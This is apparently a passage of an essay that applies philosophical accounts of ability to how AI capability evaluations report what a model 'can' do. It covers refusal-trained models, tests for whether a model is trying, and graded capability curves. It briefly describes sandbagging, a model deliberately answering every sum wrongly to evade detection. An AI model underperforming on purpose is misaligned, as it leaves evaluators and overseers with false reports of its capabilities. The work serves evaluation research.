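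The same thing happens with a model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test. If the test has 20 items with four options each, the chance that the model gets at least one right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%. It can therefore dependably get at least one item right, although there is no particular item that it is able to answer. By the formula, though, the model is able to answer an item if there is a world in which it gets that item right, and there is such a world for every item. There is even a world in which it gets all 20 right, with a probability of about one in a trillion, so by the formula it can get full marks.

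M's sampling is also partly random, so the earlier verdicts on its five rows depended on the assumption that each set-up has only one possible result. Without that assumption, some lucky series of tokens would take M past 50 tasks in rows B and C, and by the formula M would be able to do X there too. But if F includes the random numbers, M can do only what it actually does.

### Brown's sets of worlds

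Mark Brown's 1988 reply keeps possible worlds but groups them into sets. As Mandelkern (2024) explains it in *Week 2* of his seminar notes, each action open to a person corresponds to a set of worlds, one for each way the action might turn out. S can do X if, for at least one of these actions, S does X in every world in its set. In symbols, ability is ◇□X rather than ◇X, where □ means "in every world in the set".

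This answers both objections. The hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye, but every throw available to her could also miss. Every possible outcome of Kenny's pick is a red or black card, so he can pick a card that is red or black, but the outcomes are not all red and not all black. The inference fails at step 4, because a single red outcome no longer shows that he can pick a red card.

The easiest way to apply this to a model is to treat the "actions" as set-ups (prompt, tools and so on) that a user could choose, and the outcomes as the outputs that sampling might produce. M can then do X relative to F if some set-up compatible with F leads to success on every run. The guessing model fails this test on every item. In this version the user chooses the action instead of the model, which suits questions about misuse but differs considerably from what Brown was describing.

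Brown's account has difficulty with "can't". A fairly good darts player often hits the bullseye but can do nothing that guarantees it, so by Brown's standard she can't hit it. Most people would hesitate to say that. Mandelkern suggests that we affirm an ability when success is reliable and deny it when failure is reliable, which leaves a gap between the two. Ignoring a few unlikely misses narrows the gap, but doesn't close it if a miss is quite likely. Schwarz's *Posts on ability*, a series of blog entries, describes a proposal by Santorio that starts from the same observation: it sounds wrong to say that Ava, a mediocre player, is able to hit the bullseye on her next throw, and also wrong to deny it.

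The gap matters most to evaluators when they report negative findings. If M solves a task in four runs out of ten, it lacks the guarantee of success that Brown requires, but telling a security officer that M "cannot" solve the task would badly mislead them.

### Possibility and control

A person may lack control over an outcome even when an action open to them guarantees it. In an example of Schwarz's, Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, so there are worlds in which she opens the safe. Yet we would naturally say that she can't open it. Brown's sets don't remove the problem, because dialling the right digits is an action open to her and it opens the safe every time, but she doesn't know which digits to dial.

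Similarly, a model that answers "C" to every multiple-choice item will get item 7 right on every run if C happens to be correct. This success doesn't depend on lucky sampling, but the model hasn't answered the question in any sense that interests an evaluator.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Schwarz for the objection that no choice of F ensures that S's success is under S's control, but Schwarz thinks the modal analysis survives if context can also restrict what counts as doing X. He distinguishes two readings of "can". Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because something she can do would in fact open it. She can't open it *transparently*. For that, she would need to be able to make a decision that gave her good reason to believe she would open the safe, provided that opening it was in her power at all. The proviso covers people like Dotty, who wrongly believes that the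 only door of her room is locked. Dotty can still open the door transparently, because she knows what she would have to do if it were unlocked.

The transparent reading gives the desired results in Kenny's cases. A novice's decision to aim at the bullseye gives her no good reason to expect to hit it. Someone's decision to pick a card gives him good reason to expect a card that is red or black, but not to expect a red one. On the effective reading, the novice can hit the bullseye and the card-picker can pick a red card, but these claims are so weak that people rarely have them in mind. Schwarz admits that the longer he thinks about such sentences, the more inclined he is to call them true.

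His definition relies on decisions and reasons for belief, and it is unclear what these would be in a language model. A definition could instead require the model to succeed in some set of conditions when it tries, but that would need an account of trying. Evaluators can still test for at least a minimal kind of control by changing the task and checking whether the output changes with it. For example, if they shuffle the options so that the correct answer to item 7 moves from C to A, a model that can answer the question should switch to A. This test can detect both a model that guesses and one that always answers "C".

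### Whether ability depends on the speaker

If the relevant facts depend on context, people may seem to gain and lose abilities when the conversation changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jane, whose bike has been stolen. She can ride her bike given her balance and training, but not given the theft. It seems odd that her abilities should depend on which of these facts someone else is interested in.

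Jane has the balance and the training but lacks the bike, no matter who is talking. Context determines which of these conditions a speaker is describing with the words "can ride her bike". Schwarz makes a related point about possible worlds, which he regards as a frame of reference for describing the actual one. A pianist is able to play the *Moonlight Sonata* because of her dexterity and muscle memory, not because of events in some other world. Likewise, M's result of 71 tasks in row D is a fact about what happens when people train those weights on 500 solutions. It stays the same even if a reader cares only about the public product.

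This seems to me a sufficient answer to the worry about objectivity, but it doesn't pick out the facts that ought to count.

 

Garrett reports James Van Cleve's complaint that Lewis's theory doesn't settle whether a man facing a crocodile is able to get away, because he is able to given some sets of facts but not others, and no set is better than the rest. Garrett thinks Lewis would have accepted that there is no absolute "can". This hardly matters to the man, since his predicament makes it obvious which facts count, such as his running speed and the distance to the nearest tree. It is less obvious which facts count for an official deciding whether to approve M's release. She can accept both evaluators' findings without contradiction, but she still has to decide which to act on.

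### What an evaluation report would have to state

On the relative view, "M cannot find and exploit software flaws" is incomplete until the evaluators say which facts they held fixed. The STREAM standard already covers most of what they need to list. They also need to say which facts they left open and how much they varied them, such as how many prompt wordings they tried and how many times they ran each. Without this, readers can't tell a local ability from a global one, or a dependable success from a lucky one. For multiple-choice tests, evaluators should report the model's score alongside the score that guessing would produce and the result of shuffling the options.

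For row C, the evaluators might write: "With the helpful-only weights, these tools and ten attempts at each task, M exploited 48 of the 100 test programs. We used one prompt and did no fine-tuning." This is longer than "M cannot", but the security evaluator and the product evaluator could both accept it.

Evaluators who report a negative finding also need to say whose situation the fixed facts are meant to match. Adding facts never creates an ability, so a sound finding that M cannot do X relative to F covers everyone for whom all of F holds, whatever else is true of their situation. It doesn't cover anyone who can change one of those facts. For example, the fixed facts in row A include the filter, so the finding doesn't cover a thief who runs the weights on his own computers without it.

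## Ability as success when the model tries

On the relative view, a speaker may hold almost any facts fixed when saying what S can do. A much older approach singles out one supposition for every case, that S tries. The *conditional analysis* defines ability this way:

*S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X.*

David Hume explained liberty similarly in the eighteenth century, saying that people who are not prisoners move if they choose to move and stay still if they choose to stay still. G. E. Moore also used "choose" in his 1912 version. Later philosophers considered "want", "intend" and other verbs, and mostly settled on "try". Kittle (2023) explains why in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*. Choosing and intending are mental events that come before an action, and people do many things without them. On the usual view, trying is the action itself, described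 in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds.

On this analysis, S can do X if S does X in the possible world most like ours in which S tries. This fits our judgments about Susie, the small child at the dartboard, fairly well. It is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, and people are similarly reluctant to say either that she can or that she can't. Mandelkern and colleagues point out that Susie can also say "The world is everything that is the case". Small children hardly ever say this, but she speaks English and would succeed if she tried. The analysis therefore distinguishes what someone is unlikely to do from what she is unable to do, which matters when nobody has yet asked a model for an attack.

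### Red candy and a missed putt

In Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample, a man has a bowl of red candy in front of him but is unable to touch it because he has a pathological aversion to red candy. In the nearest possible world where he tries to take a piece, he doesn't have the aversion, and he takes it. So it is true that he would take a piece if he tried, even though he is unable to, which shows that the conditional is not sufficient for ability. Peter van Inwagen gives a similar case of a woman in a coma. She is unable to raise her arm, but she would raise it if she tried, since she could try only if she were awake.

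The conditional does not seem to be necessary either. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was presumably able to make it, yet it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. One reply is that the analysis covers only specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that occasion, while she kept her general ability. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, point out that on this reply nobody ever fails at something they were specifically able to do. If you reach for a coin and it slips from your fingers, you lacked the specific ability to pick it up. People also do some things, such as breathing normally, only when they are not trying to.

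The missed putt causes little trouble with models, because evaluators can run a model many times and measure how often it succeeds. Larry's case is more of a problem, because developers train models to refuse certain requests.

### Masks and finks

Philosophers found a similar problem with the dispositions of objects. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck, so fragility cannot be defined simply by the conditional "it would break if struck". The packing is a *mask*, which prevents a disposition from showing but does not remove it. A *fink* removes the disposition at the moment of the test. For example, a safety device might cut the current in a live wire as soon as someone touches it.

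Abilities can be masked too. A gymnast who is drunk or standing on a rocking boat may fall over when she tries a handstand, even though she hasn't lost the ability to do one. A perfect filter on M's answers would also be a mask. A service that switched to a weaker model whenever a user asked for an attack would contain something like a fink, because the service would lose the ability just when a user tried to use it.

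Michael Fara concluded in 2008 that abilities are dispositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, S has the ability to do X in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to do X when, in C, S tries to do X. Since a disposition can be masked without being lost, so can an ability. Larry still looks like a counterexample, because he seems to have the disposition to take the candy when he tries. Fara replies that nothing has a disposition to react to conditions it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall can't be dropped, he argues, so it is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Randolph Clarke finds this implausible because a ball's bounciness seems to depend on the rubber and not on the nail.

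Clarke also objects more generally that I may have the capacity to do X and still be, in one ordinary sense, unable to do it. This happens when something would stop me if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, because then "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". Defenders of Fara's view can answer that I lack only the specific ability.

Clarke was writing about free will, where it matters what is up to the agent. An assessment of misuse depends more on what is up to the people around the model, such as the thief who can run M without its filter.

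### Getting there by trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but let S try something other than X. On their *act conditional analysis*:

*S can do X if and only if there is some action A, practically available to S, such that S would do X if S tried to do A.*

Suppose a golfer aims to the left of a tree and a freak gust carries his ball off course. He was still able to make the shot if he would have made it by aiming to the right. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes because he can try something else, such as working on a paper, and will breathe normally while he does it. Larry can't take the candy because taking it is not practically available to him.

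The revision also helps with "cannot but". Suppose a lift has crossed wires, so that button 1 leads to the basement and button B leads to the first floor. If John tried to avoid the first floor, he would press B and arrive there. On the simple analysis, he cannot but go to the first floor. By the same reasoning he cannot but go to the basement, and these can't both be true. On the revised analysis, S cannot but do X if S ends up doing X whichever available action S tries. John can avoid either floor, so neither claim holds.

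An action is "practically available", roughly, if S could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X, or of not doing X, which normally requires S to know that it is such a way. Lizzie is on a falling plane with a hundred buttons in front of her. One turns on the autopilot, but she doesn't know which, so she is in much the same position as Maisy with the safe. Mandelkern and colleagues say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot in an objective sense, but not clearly in a subjective one. This contrast roughly matches Schwarz's effective and transparent readings. Users of a model that would comply with one strangely worded prompt are in Lizzie's position until somebody publishes the wording, except that they can usually try all the options.

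The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account as incomplete because it does not explain why taking a candy is available to most people but not to Larry. Kittle strengthens the objection by supposing that Larry does not know about his phobia. Larry can then reasonably decide to take a candy, so taking one counts as available to him, and he would take one if he tried. The analysis therefore implies that he can take one, even though he can't bring himself to try. Kittle then poses a dilemma for any repair that adds a condition of this kind. If the condition doesn't capture what it takes to be able to try, Larry is still a counterexample. If it does, it is already an account of being able to act, because trying is acting, and the conditional is redundant.

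In *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, Kearl and Wallace (2024) also object that recent conditional theories assume the ability to perform basic actions, the ones a person does directly. They suspect that no conditional theory will explain agents' abilities. Mandelkern and colleagues wanted to explain what ability sentences mean, and had already disclaimed any attempt to reduce ability to something else. A theory of meaning can use one notion of ability to clarify another. An evaluator is less free to do this because she needs a condition she can check.

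### Harding and Sharadin's definition

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to supply one. They begin with the view that they think most people in machine learning hold, usually without stating it:

*M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which M reliably does X.*

Background conditions are what earlier sections called circumstances. Harding and Sharadin include even the sampling procedure and the rule for splitting text into tokens.

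They set three requirements for an account of capability. First, it must account for *reliability*. Other things equal, the more reliably a model does X, the stronger the evidence that it can do X. How reliable it must be depends on X, and for some harmful outputs a single success may be a concern. Second, the account must separate *competence* from *performance*. Kevin, their invented expert on Ming vases, keeps his ability to spot a forgery when the lights are dim, and a model doesn't gain or lose a capability each time someone rewords the prompt. The common view meets both requirements, since it requires reliable success in only one set of conditions.

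It fails on *non-coincidence*. Suppose Kevin has memorized which of the test vases are forgeries, or picks out the ones that look worn, which all happen to be forgeries. He succeeds reliably without being able to detect forgeries in general. Harding and Sharadin give real cases of both kinds. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on a test of logical inference to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorized most of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

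Their own definition adds a condition about trying:

*M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across test items: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then M does X.*

For convenience, they say M is "trying" to do X when it produces such an output, but the definition doesn't require M to have a mind or a will. It therefore avoids one of Kittle's objections to conditional theories, that people say enzymes and asteroids can do things although neither tries to do anything.

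A good explanation of an output should predict what the model would have produced from a slightly different input. Harding and Sharadin use this idea to test behaviourally whether a model is attempting a task X. Its output counts as an attempt if it changes when evaluators alter something relevant to X and stays the same when they alter something irrelevant. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 is relevant, while replacing "+" with "plus" is not. An attempt can fail. A model that answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34 is trying to add, but both answers are too high by one.

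The evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many test items.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps in each.
3. Turn every item into an input and record the model's output.
4. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model is able to do X if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the items that remain. If there is no such set, conclude that it is not able to.

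### Counting attempts at addition

Suppose evaluators give 100 pairs of two-digit numbers to a model, N, under three prompts. Only one pair, 23 and 34, sums to 57.

| Prompt, with the numbers changed each time | Correct out of 100 | Attempts | Correct attempts | Score on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 78 | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
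| As above, but with the correct sum in place of 57 | 100 | 0 | 0 | none |

Under the plain prompt, N outputs 100 on 20 of the items, even when the evaluators change the numbers. These outputs are not attempts, although two of them are correct because the numbers happen to add up to 100. On the other 80 items, N's answer changes with the numbers but stays the same when the question is reworded, and it is correct 76 times. Excluding the non-attempts raises the score from 78% to 95%. If 95% counts as reliable, N is able to add, whatever its results under the other two prompts.

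In the last row, N scores 100 because the prompt contains the answer. To expose this, the evaluators have to change 23 to 24 in the question without changing the supplied answer, and N will still output 57. If they instead regenerate the whole prompt with the new pair, it will contain the new sum, so N will output 58 and appear to be adding.

Discarding problems the model didn't try to solve can also lower its score. For example, a benchmark might have 100 harder problems, 60 of which were in the training data with their answers. If the model repeats those answers, even when the evaluators alter the problems, and solves 20 of the remaining 40, it scores 80% overall but only 50% on the problems it tried to solve.

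The same arithmetic applies to M, which exploited 3 of the 100 test programs as deployed and 22 as a helpful-only version. Suppose that in the deployed set-up M refused 85 times and the filter stopped nothing. A refusal doesn't change when the evaluators move the flaw to another part of the program, so it is not an attempt. M therefore made 15 attempts and succeeded in 3 of them, or 20%, which is close to the helpful-only version's 22%. Its overall success rate of 3% is the rate at which it tries (15%) multiplied by the rate at which its attempts succeed (20%).

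Harding and Sharadin expect this pattern from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of refusal training that rewards the outputs human raters prefer. They argue that it mostly makes a model try to do harmful things less often, and leaves its success rate when it does try about the same. Their evidence is indirect. The method adjusts the weights much less than the original training did, a little further fine-tuning undoes it, and the right prompt can bypass it. They apply the same distinction to prompting techniques. Worked examples in the prompt help get the model to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

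The 20% needs careful interpretation because M may have attempted the 15 tasks that looked most like homework, and these may also have been the easiest. The evaluators could check this by looking at how the helpful-only version did on the same 15. Harding and Sharadin note that the number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds 55% of the time would get five successes in five attempts about once in twenty tests.

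### Where the test for trying falls short

Read literally, the behavioural test for addition would count a model that multiplies as trying to add. Such a model gives 782 for 23 + 34 and 816 for 24 + 34, and it still gives 782 if "plus" replaces "+". Harding and Sharadin's definition excludes this model, because multiplying explains its outputs better than adding does. But an evaluator has to think of multiplication before she can check for it. She could then try 22 + 35, which has the same sum as 23 + 34 but a different product.

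Sandbagging is harder to catch. A model that deliberately made every sum one too high would pass the test for trying, and the evaluators would record its wrong answers as genuine failures. Changing the inputs wouldn't help if the model adds one to every answer, so the evaluators would need some other kind of evidence.

Open-ended tasks also make it unclear what counts as the same output. M may write a different exploit each time it runs, even from an identical prompt. Evaluators could rename the variables in a test program and check whether M still attacks the same flaw, then move the flaw and check whether M attacks it in its new location. This can work, but it requires judgement about every task. Harding and Sharadin admit that for some abilities, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. They also accept that behaviour alone can't distinguish two abilities that would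 always produce the same outputs, and suggest examining the model's internal computations in such cases.

### The perfectly trained refuser

Harding and Sharadin's hardest case is a model whose refusal training worked completely. In their example, the model never tries to produce hate speech, however cleverly anyone words the prompt. They find it natural to say that the training has removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, in which case their definition implies that it is able to. The case resembles that of Larry and his candy. Harding and Sharadin are not sure that the conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little, but they grant it for the sake of argument.

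The protocol gives no clear answer either. Every output is a refusal, so the evaluators discard them all at step 4 and have nothing to score at step 5. The same would happen with a tiny model that produced only gibberish. It would be absurd to credit that model with an ability because it had never failed an attempt. If there are few or no attempts, the evaluators should report that they have no result.

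Harding and Sharadin's proposed repair is to borrow the act conditional analysis. The refuser is then able to produce hate speech only if some practically available action would lead to it. In a text-only model, they suggest, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. In symbols, the availability of A, given an input and a set of background conditions, is

p(A) = Σ P(y), summed over all the output strings y that count as doing A.

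For the refuser, p(A) is close to zero for every A that would amount to producing hate speech, so the repaired account implies that it is unable to produce hate speech, which is the verdict they wanted. The repair also gives a sensible result for imperfect refusers. A model that always declines to "write an exploit" may readily list the inputs that crash a program and then explain one of the crashes. If this produces a working exploit, the model was able to write one by trying to do something else.

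But p(A) is a matter of degree, and ordinary sampling gives almost every string a nonzero probability. If a model complies once in a million runs, someone who runs it a million times has a 63% chance of seeing it comply at least once. Whether the action is "available" therefore depends on how many times a user can run the model.

The repair also brings Harding and Sharadin back towards the view they set out to replace. Suppose that in some set of conditions M is 80% likely to do A, and that doing A leads to X nine times out of ten. M then does X in at least 72% of runs, so it does X fairly reliably in some set of conditions. If M is very unlikely to do A, then A is not available. The probabilities determine the result in both cases, and the conditional about trying adds little. This is a numerical version of the second half of Kittle's dilemma. The check that success is not a coincidence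 is all that remains of Harding and Sharadin's addition, and evaluators can use it whatever they think of the conditional.

If a model is identified with its weights, the refuser is better described as unable than as able but unwilling. An unwilling person could usually act differently if she changed her mind. No prompt makes the refuser act differently, so only new weights could play the part of a change of mind, and new weights would make it a different model. Vetter and Jaster reach a similar conclusion about people. They argue that, in at least one important sense of "ability", an agent must be able to initiate the action as well as have the right mechanism for it.

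The mechanism still matters for security. Vetter and Jaster describe two kinds of coma that can be distinguished on Kadri Vihvelin's account. One disables whatever would move the woman's arm if she tried to raise it. The other leaves that intact and only prevents her from trying. Refusal training might similarly erase the information in a model about software flaws, or leave it in place and keep the model from ever using it. The two models could respond identically to every prompt, yet a thief who retrained them would probably have much less work to do on the second. An evaluator who reports that a model trained to refuse "cannot" write exploits should therefore add that this holds for its present weights, and that prompting doesn't show whether the information was erased or is still there.

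### Whether any set-up should count

Both Harding and Sharadin's definition and the common view require success in only *some* set of background conditions. Kittle's example shows a good reason for this. Mary can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty can do it only while listening to classical music. Both have the ability, but they would fail a test in a silent room. Surroundings also affect models differently, so testing them all with the same prompt may hide what some can do.

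But a search through enough set-ups will sometimes succeed by luck. If a model guesses at random on 20 four-option questions, it has about a 0.09% chance of getting 12 or more right. If evaluators try 1,000 prompts and the model guesses afresh each time, there is about a 61% chance that at least one prompt will reach that score. Testing the winning prompt on new questions would show that it is no better than the others.

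The test for trying excludes a prompt that contains the answer, as with N, but it does not exclude other help from the set-up, such as a calculator. If N passes 23 and 34 to a calculator and returns 57, and its output changes with the numbers but not with the wording of the question, then N tries to add and succeeds. Harding and Sharadin treat such tools as background conditions, so on their definition N is able to add even if it could not add the numbers itself. They suggest that very complex scaffolding should count as part of a new model, but a calculator is too simple to qualify. It may be clearer to say that N is able to add with a calculator, and to leave open whether it can add without one.

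Hints raise the same question to different degrees. A prompt might include an explanation of buffer overflows (flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory), the fact that the test program contains one, or the number of the faulty line. M could pass the test for trying in all three cases, because it still has to write an exploit that fits the program. A general explanation can be part of a reasonable set-up, since anyone can paste it into a prompt. But someone has to find the flaw before they can give M the line number, so success with that hint may show that M can exploit a flaw, but not that it can find one.

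## Ability as a matter of degree

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed "reliably" but doesn't specify a success rate. M's developer set the threshold at 50 tasks out of 100, so scores of 3 and 48 both count as "cannot". Some philosophers and AI researchers think it is more accurate to state how much of an ability someone has, and to treat the line between "can" and "cannot" as something people draw afterwards.

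### Success in a proportion of situations

Romy Jaster's 2020 book *Agents' abilities* develops one account of this kind, on which a person has an ability if she succeeds across "a sufficient proportion of modal space". Roughly, she is able to do X if she does X in enough of the relevant possible situations in which she is properly motivated to do it. A professional darts player hits the bullseye in a larger proportion of those situations than Susie does, so the professional has more of the ability. Accounts that define ability by a single possible success, or by what would happen if someone tried, have trouble with this comparison because they allow only a yes or a no.

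The relevant situations can vary too. Jaster notes that some people can do a handstand but very few can do one while drunk. On her account, the second claim concerns a smaller and harder set of situations. Maier also used a proportion, but he counted the situations in which an action is an option, while Jaster counts those in which it succeeds.

One can also describe the same scale in reverse, as degrees of fallibility. In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) thinks philosophers still lack an adequate account of fallibility. He writes that perhaps the most natural account equates an ability's fallibility with the proportion of failures among the scenarios in which the person tries. But there are infinitely many scenarios, so a proportion makes sense only if they are weighted, and different weights produce different proportions. Evaluators choose such weights whenever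 they decide how many easy and hard items to put in a test, though they don't usually describe it that way.

### Capability as a curve

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, avoid the problem of weights by treating different situations separately. They regard a model's capabilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. An engineer would measure fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks, rather than the percentage of assorted knocks it survives.

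Not every disposition is an ability, though. Barbara Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of being disposed to get angry when provoked. Voudouris and colleagues draw a related line by asking what makes the behaviour more or less likely. A *capability* is a disposition whose probability of showing itself varies with the demands of the task. A *propensity* is one whose probability varies with incentives, such as a user's plea that the request is urgent or a hint that someone is monitoring the conversation. They write both in the same form:

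p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct answer. π stands for the features of the situation, and θ for the properties of the system, that affect whether v occurs. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability of the behaviour given that situation and that system. To measure a capability, evaluators keep the system fixed, vary the demands in π and record how often v occurs. The resulting curve (or surface, if several demands vary) is the measurement. Evaluators don't need to know what happens inside the model, just as an engineer can measure fragility without a theory of molecular bonds.

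Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. They suppose that success depends on the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Evaluators can rate every problem on these features before testing any model. They then vary the features to see where success falls off, which might happen suddenly after a certain number of steps or gradually as the numbers get longer. To measure a propensity, they would keep the request the same and vary the user's justification, the apparent urgency and the signs of oversight.

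The distinction also applies to M as deployed. Incentives mainly affect how often it attempts a task, and demands mainly affect how often its attempts succeed, although a model might also give up more often on harder tasks.

Propensities may need a curve of a different shape. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more capability never makes success less likely in the standard models, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. A very reckless model and a very cautious one will both choose badly between a safe $10 and a good gamble. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill:

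P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

θ is now the strength of the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how steep the sides are, and A scales the peak to 1. If u is infinite, so that too much is never a problem, the formula turns into an ordinary capability curve. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards and away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. A failed task may therefore reflect excessive caution even when the model never refuses.

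### The same average from different curves

Suppose a single number d summarizes how demanding a task is, and model Q succeeds with probability

1/(1 + exp(d − θ)), with θ = 2.

Q's ability, θ, is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A second model, R, has the same θ, but its success rate falls over a range of demand four times as wide, because its formula divides d − θ by 4.

| Demand of the task (d) | Q's chance of success | R's chance of success |
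|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Q will score about 69% on a test divided equally between tasks at levels 0 and 2, but about 31% on one divided equally between levels 2 and 4, although Q has not changed. On a test divided equally between levels 0 and 4, Q and R will both score 50%. That shared average does not show that R is more than ten times as likely as Q to succeed at level 6, which matters to anyone worried about tasks at that level.

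Voudouris and colleagues make this complaint about *MATH*, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. You can't tell from a score of 62.5% which features of the problems caused the failures, or how the model would do on problems with different features. They compare it to testing a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five of the eight respond, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. This number tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would change with a different set of indicators.

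They also object that benchmark scores often fail to separate the model from its filters, tools and instructions, and that many benchmarks have weak foundations. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, in which nearly half targeted something whose definition was contested or missing, and fewer than one in six used statistical tests to support comparisons. Finally, they object that benchmarks stop working once models surpass people, because benchmarks need human-written items with known answers. This seems too strong, since if M's exploit reveals the contents of a protected file, it counts as a success whether or not any person could have written it.

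Voudouris and colleagues make a similar case against elicitation. Red teamers, who write prompts intended to provoke harmful behaviour, explore a small and deliberately extreme part of π. Finding one harmful answer doesn't show how the probability of such answers changes with incentives. In an uplift study, where people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help, the result also depends on their skill, motivation and teamwork. These are good reasons not to treat the results as measurements of a disposition. But if an official has been told that M never produces working exploits, a single working exploit proves that false, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that elicitation reveals possible failures.

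### What the evaluator assumes

Drawing a curve also requires assumptions, and so does reporting an average. Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson, in *Position*, analysed the same test results under four theories of capability that psychologists and educational researchers developed for people:

- *Classical test theory* treats a score as a true score plus random error, so capability is just average performance.
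- *Item response theory* infers an ability and the difficulty of each question together, much as in Q's curve, so success on hard questions can count for more.
- *Cognitive diagnostic models* give the model a level of mastery for each of several skills and specify which skills each question needs.
- *Bayesian network skill models* also allow one skill to depend on another.

They tested seven small open models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks such as spotting sarcasm and recommending films, and sampled 20 rephrasings of each question. The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order, but sometimes gave different estimates of ability for the same score. One model was equally accurate at deciding whether words belonged to a category and at spotting sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability at sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were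 easier. The skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. If the models recommended films badly, the simpler theory could attribute this only to poor social reasoning, whereas the network could attribute part of it to a lack of world knowledge and gave markedly higher social scores.

Accuracy on the original wording of the questions also differed from average accuracy over the rephrasings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction depending on the model and task. On questions about causation, two smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same families with the original wording, but lower when Jo and Wilson averaged over the rephrasings. Adding more questions would not necessarily correct errors caused by wording, because the people who write a benchmark tend to phrase all its questions in a similar way.

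The models were small. In a limited trial with the larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were generally smaller, roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Jo and Wilson recognize that many developers use benchmarks as quick engineering checks and don't need a theory for that. But they argue that the assumptions matter once people reuse the scores as evidence of progress or safety.

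Voudouris and colleagues also criticize item response theory because evaluators usually infer a question's difficulty from how many models fail it, so "difficult" means only "often failed". A model's measured ability can then change when someone adds other models to the comparison, even though the model itself is the same. They propose rating the demands of each task independently of how any model performs.

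### Predicting success on unseen tasks

The largest attempt to do this is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which shares an author with the paper by Voudouris and colleagues. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual a question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+". GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success against each demand.

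As with Q, a model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In the preprint of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, which had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

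The ratings also help to explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. The first contains school-level word problems, and the last contains olympiad problems that demand much more reasoning. The third demands less reasoning than the second but also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. In their supplementary material, Zhou and colleagues accordingly suggest asking how much language models reason rather than whether they can.

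For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to estimate the chance that the model would succeed on a question, given the question's 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this program with a fine-tuned language model given the question's text and with a program given only a numerical summary of its words. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

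| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

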